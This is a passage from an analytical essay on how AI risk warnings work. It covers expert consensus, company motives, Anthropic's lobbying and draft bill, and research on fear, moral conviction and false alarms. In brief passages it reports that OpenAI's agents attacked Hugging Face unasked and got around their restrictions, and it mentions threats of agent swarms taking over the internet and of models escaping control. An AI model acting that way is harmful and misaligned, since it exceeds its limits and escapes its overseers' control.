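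The much smaller network of AI safety researchers comes closer to what Haas described. They share a vocabulary and a fear, and they increasingly support the same policies, outside testing and incident reporting. Some have also gone into government, as Haas's ecologists did. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute. But many of these researchers entered the field because they were already worried, so an official learns less from their agreement than if they had started out divided.

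### Building AI, predicting it and governing it

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about the danger of AI, and differences in their skill at building neural networks can't explain why. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Bengio thinks the effects could be catastrophic, while LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero.

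Researchers' forecasts also contain some oddities. In the 2024 survey, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to defend, and Grace's team could not fully explain it. There is a similar problem with extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got a median of 5 percent when they asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10 percent when they asked about this happening through human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be the likelier event. (Different people answered the two versions, so this doesn't mean that individuals contradicted themselves.)

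AI researchers have predicted the speed of progress better than most people. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Outsiders therefore have reason to take Dario Amodei or Sam Altman fairly seriously when they say what AI will soon be able to do, especially since both can see unreleased models.

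That record doesn't carry over to forecasts of catastrophe, because there are no past cases to score. Amodei has at least put a date on one, writing in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. That period runs from March to September 2027, but a swarm could gain this capability without anyone finding out.

Policy requires different knowledge, such as how officials use discretion and how companies get around rules. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that AI researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay little attention to social science. They also tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, which treats disagreement as a lack of information. These attitudes do little to qualify them to choose between a licensing agency and a liability rule.

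Some relevant expertise lies outside computer science. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extrapolated upward forever. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that a later model will at some point pass humans. This seems a good enough reply to the complaint about a single quantity, but a weaker one to the point about experiments, which can take a long time however clever the experimenter is. How much that would slow an AI depends on the field. A program can test a computer exploit in seconds, while a drug trial takes years.

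### What people do when they learn that experts agree

Campaigners collect signatures partly in the hope that visible agreement will move the public. The best test of this idea comes from research on climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Bojana Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 10,527 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group read this and also that 88 percent of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

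The table gives the effects of the plain 97 percent message in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the share of the control group that the average reader of the message would outscore, assuming bell-shaped distributions. In that column, 50 percent means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect | Share of control group outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
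| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | About 50% |

The message gave people a more accurate view of what climate scientists think and changed their own beliefs slightly, but their support for public action stayed about the same. The effect on worry was small enough to be chance. Adding that scientists see a crisis made no difference. The message worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less or leaned right, which suggests that it doesn't only reach people who already agree.

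The findings of Večkalov and colleagues are not enough reason to write off consensus messages entirely. Their study used convenience samples, and each participant saw one short message, whereas real campaigns go on for years. Changed beliefs could also raise support for action slowly and indirectly. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that a list of famous names leads directly to demands for a new law.

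An honest AI version of the climate consensus message would probably be weaker. The nearest equivalent to the 97 percent agreement among climate scientists is that half of the AI researchers who answered a survey see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Climate scientists also agree about something they have measured, while AI researchers are guessing about the future. And the climate message works by correcting people who underestimate how much scientists agree. After three years of open letters, many people may already suppose that AI researchers are frightened, in which case the true figures might reassure them.

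To isolate the effect of the messenger, a researcher would show everybody the same AI warning and randomly vary whether it came from, say, an academic, a company chief or a former employee. No well-known study of AI warnings has done this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard, but it did not randomize the speakers, and the audience was very unusual. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 percent, ten times the median that Grace and colleagues found among researchers in 2023. It is plausible, but at present only a hunch, that a resignation persuades people better than a chief executive's essay does.

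### Baptists, bootleggers and "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Company leaders are the strangest messengers because they are warning people about their own product. In a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Bruce Yandle described a mechanism that might explain why they do this. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed their legal competition for a day. Without needing to coordinate, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers quietly profited from it.

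In Yandle's model, regulation can outlast the moral campaign for it, because the bootleggers still have a reason to defend the law after the Baptists lose interest. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and company chiefs as the bootleggers.

Critics usually accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers the rules toward its own benefit. A company chief's sincerity does not refute this, since the same person can support a rule on moral grounds and profit from it.

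Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, became the main test case. He published the essay days after Coxon resigned. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anybody asking them to. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now an extra year or two would be useful. He proposed three steps:

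1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

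Only the first of Amodei's three steps for pacing AI development bound Anthropic to anything. He says parts of the second are legally difficult without government help, presumably because rivals who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislation caught up, and that he supported restrictions on chip sales to China.

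Critics quickly pointed to financial motives. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft for a public share offering. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger found it suspicious that Altman and Elon Musk, Amodei's fiercest rivals, agreed with him within a day. Kinzinger called embedded evaluators possibly "a good idea", but thought that only giant companies could easily afford them, so the rule would protect those companies from startups. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports interpretations of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy to a proposal that is nowhere near enough.

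Kinzinger overstates how much the rivals agreed on. Altman endorsed pacing and promised to admit evaluators, but Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Better evidence for the suspicion is Amodei's statement in the essay that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Any company in the lead would like a slowdown on those terms, but so would a sincere company that feared being overtaken by a careless one. The statement therefore does little to settle whether the suspicion is right.

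### Alexander's reply

Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, from October 2026, disputes the charge that companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to capture the regulator. He considers all three versions "clearly false" and gives three arguments against them.

He first says that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, citing the Grace survey, Hinton, Bengio and the people who quit. This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger. It is weaker evidence that outsiders and insiders are equally concerned, because Grace's team thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the frontier companies. Hinton is also an odd choice of outsider, since he worked at Google until 2023. And in Yandle's story, the Baptists are useful to the bootleggers because they are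 independent.

He next argues that the company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a debate about the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in tech, and a 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organizations to cooperate on safety. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired that year, proposed a coalition of labs that would work with an international body. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, didn't see how that would help the company beat its competitors. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

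Amodei's early record seems the hardest evidence for cynics to explain away, especially the material from 2017, which covers the remedy as well as the danger. He wanted the labs to coordinate years before he had a lead to protect. This doesn't show that every later proposal is free of self-interest, since someone can hold the same belief for a decade and still draft a bill that suits his company.

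Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is the weakest of his arguments, because companies do adopt foolish strategies. Frightening people can backfire, and Kinzinger himself traces much of the backlash against data centers to the industry's predictions about jobs. But the warnings didn't scare off investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, though that doesn't show that the warnings helped.

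### What the companies asked legislators for

A company's positions on actual bills are better evidence than speculation about its motives. It can be expected to support rules that bind itself if it meant its warnings, and rules that fall hardest on small developers if it warned in order to keep out rivals. The table lists the main positions of the two leading American companies.

| Date | Company | Position | Whom it would help or bind |
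|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Altman asks the Senate for an agency to license powerful models | Could keep out rivals |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Opposes SB 1047 in California | Spares OpenAI a binding rule |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Asks for a weaker SB 1047, gets some of its changes, then says that the benefits probably outweigh the costs | Binds Anthropic, less than the original |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Altman tells the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous | Spares OpenAI a binding rule |
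| 2025 | Anthropic | Lobbies against a federal ban on state AI laws | Leaves Anthropic open to state rules |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Circulates a draft federal bill that overrides some state laws | Binds Anthropic, with a high bar for blocking a model |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei proposes legal speed limits on self-improving AI | Binds Anthropic and its rivals |

OpenAI's record fits the theory of regulatory capture only in 2023. After that, it looks like ordinary corporate resistance to regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group formed in 2025 to oppose strict state AI laws. By September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying Congress to act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

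Anthropic's record is more mixed. Albergotti reported in *Anthropic has been lobbying Congress to oppose a bill* that in 2025 the company fought the proposed ban on state laws, even though one national rulebook would have been simpler for it. Its draft bill of October 2026 then surprised many of its allies. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent and foreseeable risk of disaster from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill defined disaster as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority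 to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

The theory that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors fits Anthropic's bill poorly. The June framework on which Anthropic based the bill covers only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those limits exempt nearly every startup. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, nonetheless complained that the bill's lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

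Most of the other critics thought the bill was too weak. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the bill would ignore AI-powered fraud, and that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on anyone.

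Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes, was kinder. He judged the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from that summer, mainly on the power to write new rules and order emergency shutdowns, but better on auditors' access to information. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still limit those powers if they didn't trust a president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and the government had forced it to suspend its best models in June. Self-interest and a principled fear of state power would both lead a company to favor the same clause, so we can't tell from the bill's text which motive was behind it.

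Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the parts of the draft bill that override state laws and to look again at the thresholds. He also said that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to be in the draft. thezvi was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

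A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei meant these as a minimum and opposed broadly overriding state laws. His proposal is much stricter than the October draft, although an essay is a weaker commitment than a bill.

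In this record, the companies offered the state strikingly little power, despite worries that their warnings are a way to enlarge it. In September Amodei feared that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, but the bill his company was circulating in October would require officials to get a judge's permission to stop a model. OpenAI mostly asked for less regulation than legislators had proposed. The companies do seem to have steered policy toward their own interests, mainly by trying to keep the rules they would face mild.

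### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a statement that concludes, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's statement on extinction risk in 2023. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports the new statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". The signers also accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The statement came out on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

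The early signers included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and Pinker. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice in the movement to speed up AI. Pinker doubts the superintelligence that the Center for AI Safety fears, and Verdon wants to reach it sooner. Their agreement is therefore about Anthropic's conduct, and they should not be counted among the experts who expect a catastrophe.

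Few of the signers have credentials relevant to the accusation. Glashow, for example, is a particle physicist. Hart's expertise is more relevant than it may seem, because he won his prize for work on what happens when contracts can't cover every case, and the company is accused of making promises nobody can enforce. The question of commercial motive also applies to the signers, since Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face.

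In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures weren't adequate. This is the most important accusation, and readers can check it without trusting the accusers. The allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York is partly interpretation, because it sought changes to California's SB 1047 and then gave the amended bill guarded support. Whether Anthropic is "safe" is a judgment, and Exame notes that the signers hadn't tested its models.

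The statement asks people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but doesn't ask any government to act. The day before the share sale went ahead, Max Tegmark, who signed the statement and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice before risking the lives of their loved ones.

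## Fear, moral urgency and the language of emergency

People who warn about AI can frighten their audience, accuse somebody of doing wrong, or insist that time is short. Campaigners often do all three in one paragraph, but they are distinct. Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone is frightening, but he accused nobody. The pause letter's complaint about unelected tech leaders is a moral one. Max Tegmark was mainly making a claim about time when he said, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over," a remark Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* quoted in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025).

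Fear, moral urgency and the language of emergency can each justify a different use of state authority. A good safety test may satisfy a frightened person, but someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong will probably still want the law to forbid it. A person who thinks there are two years left may accept a measure that skips the usual hearings, which is also the reasoning behind emergency powers in law.

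### Fear with and without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to persuade people to act against it. Fear appeals puzzled researchers for decades because they worked in some experiments and backfired in others. The communication scholar Kim Witte offered an explanation in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, and called it the extended parallel process model. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) describes two judgments that people make when they hear a warning:

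1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they stop there and do nothing.
2. They judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

People who think they can deal with a serious threat try to control the danger. Someone who worries about skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will wear it. People who see a serious threat and no remedy try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting the message as manipulation. In Witte's terms, people reach the critical point when the threat starts to outweigh efficacy, their belief that they can deal with it. A message that makes the threat scarier and adds nothing about the remedy can push people past that point and make them less likely to act than before.

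Radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, shows what happens when people stop at the first judgment. In 1988 American officials advised some 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, partly because people assumed their own homes had less radon than average. The response to Chernobyl shows why the second judgment matters. After the accident, European authorities reassured people that reactors in their own countries were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

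Witte put nuclear accidents and DNA technology among the hazards that people dread and feel powerless against. AI probably belongs with them. Soares told Wong that "we've run out of time" to develop adequate safeguards, a warning that presents a threat without a remedy. The 2026 essay *Defeatism as Disempowerment* argues that such warnings discourage the collective action needed to get AI regulated.

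Witte's model fits politics less well than it fits personal health choices such as wearing sunscreen. She counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor, like denial, as a way of controlling fear. But protest is one of the few things these people can do about the reactor, and it sometimes works. Anger that probably means a health educator has failed may mean that a campaigner for a new law has succeeded. Efficacy is also more complicated in politics, because people can believe that a law would work and still think their own vote or letter won't affect whether it passes.

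### What the experiments on fear found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles reporting experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in all. Each experiment compared a group that received a frightening message with one that received a milder message or none. The outcome was a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behavior. The table gives the main effects in standard deviations.

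| Comparison | Effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 248 |
| Message says that the response works or is feasible | 0.43 | 92 |
| Message does not say this | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |
| Very frightening message against a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | 21 |

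An effect of 0.29 means that the average person who got the frightening message outscored about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect is modest but larger than that of the climate consensus message on people's beliefs and worry.

These results support half of Witte's account. Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they mentioned a remedy, but they still worked without one, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. They also found no good evidence that mentioning death makes a message less effective, although *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists people's avoidance of thoughts about death among the obstacles to talking about extinction. The last row of the table shows that making a moderately frightening message scarier had no detectable further effect, though this result comes from only 21 samples.

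Studies that mentioned a remedy may have differed from the others in additional ways, which could distort a comparison of their averages, so it helps to look at experiments that varied the remedy directly. In a 1966 experiment by Godwin Chu, the effect of a frightening message was 0.36 when the remedy seemed weak, 0.52 when it seemed moderately good and 1.71 when it seemed very good. Other experiments in the collection show little difference or even the reverse.

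Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some hold that they trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. A later review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that frightening messages changed attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and the frightening version of its message didn't raise the number of people who got a tetanus vaccine.

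The larger difficulty is that this research is mostly about how people look after themselves. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed, 202 concerned health, and the average participant was 23 years old. Supporting a law on a questionnaire is easier than giving up smoking, so fear might have more effect there. On the other hand, a smoker benefits from quitting, while a person who supports AI regulation is protected only if enough other people support it too and the government then regulates competently.

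Some evidence from Covid bears more closely on state power. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* cites a study in which people with more fearful personalities were more willing to accept restrictions meant to slow the virus. Critics such as Bate and Lind would expect this. But people with fearful personalities have them before they hear any warning, so we can't infer from this finding how many people a frightening message would win over.

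### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna Roniger ran one of the first experiments on emotion in AI warnings for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read an article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the danger, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The experiment dates from around 2023, when most people had barely used a chatbot, and its results may not hold for a public that has since read about AI agents breaking into companies.

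| Outcome | Which article did most | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear | 9% gave the highest of seven ratings, against 2% of the control group |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Hope, by a statistically insignificant margin | All three articles raised support above the control group's |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear | Readers who felt hopeful supported it less |
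| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope | Small effects |

So the article that frightened people most did not do best at winning support for regulation. Roniger found that people who felt afraid were more likely to support an agency, but also that the hopeful article was more credible and gave readers more confidence that regulation would work. This is roughly what Witte's model would lead one to expect. (The hopeful article still told people that AI might cause a catastrophe, so its success does not mean that reassurance produces support for regulation.)

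The results for the agency and the pause may differ because supporting a pause mostly requires people to believe that the danger is serious, while supporting an agency also requires them to believe that officials can do something useful about it, perhaps for decades. If so, fear is better at winning support for stopping something than for a permanent institution, and people who worry about lasting state power may be worrying about the wrong kind of message.

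Roniger's dissertation alone is limited support for these conclusions. She wrote the articles herself and used only one for each emotional tone, so something else about the writing could account for the differences. She also said that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and was unsure of her choice of statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another early experiment, in which 1,794 people in three countries read stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, and stories about individual victims raised it more than stories with statistics. The experimenters measured concern immediately before and after the reading, so some readers may have given the answer they thought was expected.

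A link between an emotion and a policy opinion also doesn't show that a message can use that link to change the opinion. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a climate experiment with 1,654 people, some of whom read messages from an imagined person or child of the future. Differences in people's emotions accounted for 47 percent of the variation in their support for climate policy, but the messages didn't measurably change fear, hope, guilt or motivation. The child's message made people very slightly less relaxed (by 0.14), and each point of relaxation was associated with 0.29 less support for policy. Multiplying the two gives a gain in support of only about 0.04.

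*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that survey respondents who feared AI might become uncontrollable were more likely to consider existing regulation insufficient, and that views on whether it was adequate were among the best predictors of support for legal requirements. These are only correlations, but if views on adequacy do affect support, a government could reduce the demand for new powers by showing that it uses its present ones well, without persuading anybody that AI is safe.

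### "Emergency" and "crisis"

Climate campaigners have already tried to create urgency by changing a word. In 2019 *The Guardian* said it would prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". Its editor, Katharine Viner, thought the older phrase sounded "rather passive and gentle", according to USC Price School.

*Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested the new vocabulary. Participants saw news stories in the form of tweets, which were randomly varied to use "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The stories also varied in whether they covered the effects of climate change, actions against it, or both. According to Grist, the terms made no difference to people's emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help. The only effect of "emergency" was to make the news seem slightly less credible.

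The topic of the stories mattered more. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that news about the effects of climate change left people more afraid, less hopeful and less convinced that anything would work than news about action did.

A larger experiment had a similar result three years later. For *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms. The researchers write in the USC Schaeffer Center's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* that they found no evidence that the newer terms increased urgency, support for policies or willingness to act. "Climate justice" did worst, probably because it was the least familiar. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded alike. Večkalov and colleagues likewise found no extra effect when they added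 that scientists consider climate change a crisis.

Feldman and Hart didn't measure the effect of hearing "emergency" for years, which could either build support or wear people out. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) responds to the null results by pointing to moral, historical and legal reasons, besides persuasion, for choosing words precisely. That seems fair, but those reasons can count against "emergency" as easily as for it, because the word can have legal consequences that a newspaper editor doesn't intend.

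The comparison with AI is imperfect because Americans had decades to form opinions about climate change before anyone renamed it, while many people are still making up their minds about superintelligence. A strong word might have more effect on unsettled opinions. Still, these experiments provide no evidence that calling AI an emergency is enough to make people hand over power.

### Moral conviction

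The psychologist Linda Skitka has long studied moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue reflects a fundamental belief about right and wrong. She usually measures it by asking people how closely a view is connected to their core moral beliefs. Moral conviction differs from strength of opinion, since two people can care equally about a tax, one because she thinks it is unjust and the other because it is expensive.

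Moral conviction makes people more likely to act. Skitka and Christopher Bauman reported in 2008 that Americans on both the left and the right who saw their choice of presidential candidate as a moral matter were more likely to have voted in 2000, even allowing for how strongly they identified with a party.

Moral conviction also makes people less willing to cooperate and compromise. In experiments that Skitka, Bauman and Edward Sargis published in 2005, people with strong moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them. Groups discussing a morally charged issue cooperated less and found it harder to agree even on a procedure for settling the dispute. The political scientist Timothy Ryan found in 2017 that people with moralized attitudes opposed compromises and punished politicians who made them, on economic issues as well as social ones. Some gave up material gains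 rather than see the other side get something.

The best evidence on moral warnings about technology comes from three experiments with about 4,800 Americans, which Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues published in 2022. Participants read arguments against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms, some of them moral and others practical, such as arguments about cost. Both kinds persuaded people, but the moral arguments also made them see the issue in more moral terms and become less willing to compromise, while the practical ones made them see it in less moral terms. That side effect may suit a campaigner who wants a total ban, but it would probably hinder one who wants a negotiated limit on the pace of development. "Pacing the Frontier", for example, would very likely have lost some of its signers if it had called AI research wicked.

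Moral conviction doesn't always lead people to favor a stronger state. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle studied attitudes to physician-assisted suicide while the U.S. Supreme Court was considering a case about it. People with stronger moral convictions on the issue trusted the Court less to make the right decision. They cared more about getting a particular outcome than about having an authority decide. By the same logic, someone who thinks superintelligence is immoral might welcome a ban but distrust a licensing agency, because the agency could approve it.

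### Do missed deadlines cost credibility?

Urgency has a risk that fear and condemnation don't, because a deadline can pass. Critics say this has already happened to AI warnings. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many users. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever humans can) "effectively proven wrong". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who also wants AI regulated, thinks overselling does damage. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he warns of "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

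Some campaigners have made their warnings easy to criticise. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and may then wipe out humanity. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* quotes Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". Most people will read the date in a title as a prediction, even though a scenario can illustrate one possibility without being a forecast.

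Other examples are weaker than they look. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement gives a date for a catastrophe, so neither has missed one. Critics often mention that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, but the company was worried about misuse such as disinformation, and nobody there predicted the end of the world. Tegmark's two years don't end until August 2027. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Russell can reasonably say this, but people who say they have run out of time can't easily do so.

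In a 2021 paper, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck counted 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, 48 of which had passed their dates without coming true. They argued that such predictions undermine trust in science, but they didn't measure whether trust fell. The best evidence on whether warnings that don't come true reduce trust comes from weather warnings, because officials issue many of them and researchers can check what people did next.

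- **Tornadoes.** Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, a period when roughly three in four tornado warnings were false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people. The likely reason is that residents had stopped taking shelter.
- **Hurricanes.** Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked South Carolina residents about two hurricanes in 1996 that threatened the state and then came ashore elsewhere. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.
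- **Icy roads.** In laboratory experiments, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to treat roads against ice. A lower rate of false alarms improved their trust and decisions only slightly. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more.

False alarms do lead people to discount later warnings, but this seems to take many false alarms, and people forgive some of them. The hurricane study may fit AI better than the tornado study because the hurricanes were visibly dangerous and hit somebody else, and a near miss can confirm that a hazard exists. LeClerc and Joslyn's result also suggests a simple precaution for people who warn about AI: stating a probability along with any date.

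Events in Washington also support this. Less than a year after officials declared the warnings wrong, Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview alarmed the same administration, and Trump signed the June 2026 order. Even if the campaigners had lost credibility in 2025, officials still reacted once a model worried them. This is only one case, and the officials may have trusted the evidence about the model while still distrusting the campaigners.

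### When a low-probability warning doesn't come true

People who warn of disaster have a good reply to the charge of crying wolf. If they said the disaster had a 10 percent chance of happening, they also expected a 90 percent chance that it wouldn't, so a decade without it is only weak evidence that they were wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how much a safe decade should count against someone who warned of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a warner puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10 percent, a skeptic puts it at 0.1 percent, and you think they are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, you should multiply the odds in the warner's favor by 0.9 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.9, which lowers them from even to about 9 to 10. If the warner had said 90 percent, you would multiply by 0.1 ÷ 0.999, and the odds would fall to about 1 to 10.

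Someone who warns of a disaster that doesn't happen can reply that they gave it only a 10 percent chance, but this reply gets weaker with repetition. If they warn of ten independent disasters at 10 percent each, and their estimates are right, the chance that none happens is about 35 percent. The reply is also unavailable to anyone who spoke as if catastrophe were certain and mentioned the 10 percent only afterwards.

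Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct warning of extinction, so any audience that checks will find that the warning hasn't come true. It is fairer to judge the people who give such warnings by what should happen earlier if they are right, such as AI systems getting around their restrictions. OpenAI's agents did that in July 2026. That doesn't show that extinction will follow, but a skeptic who had said AI would do nothing of the kind should have lost some credibility too.

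A warning can justify action even if it will probably prove false. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is greater than C ÷ L. If the loss is 50 times the cost, that threshold is 2 percent, and a government that acted on warnings with exactly that probability would be responding to a false alarm 49 times out of 50.

This argument can seem to justify almost any precaution at almost any probability, because the loss from extinction, L, is so large. One answer is that precautions often don't work. If a measure with cost C would remove only a fraction e of the risk, the threshold rises to C ÷ (e × L), so a law that prevents a tenth of the danger needs a probability ten times higher than one that prevents all of it at the same cost. C also includes the cost of whatever the government does with its new powers after the danger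 has passed, which Bate would say frightened people leave out.

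## What warnings do to public opinion

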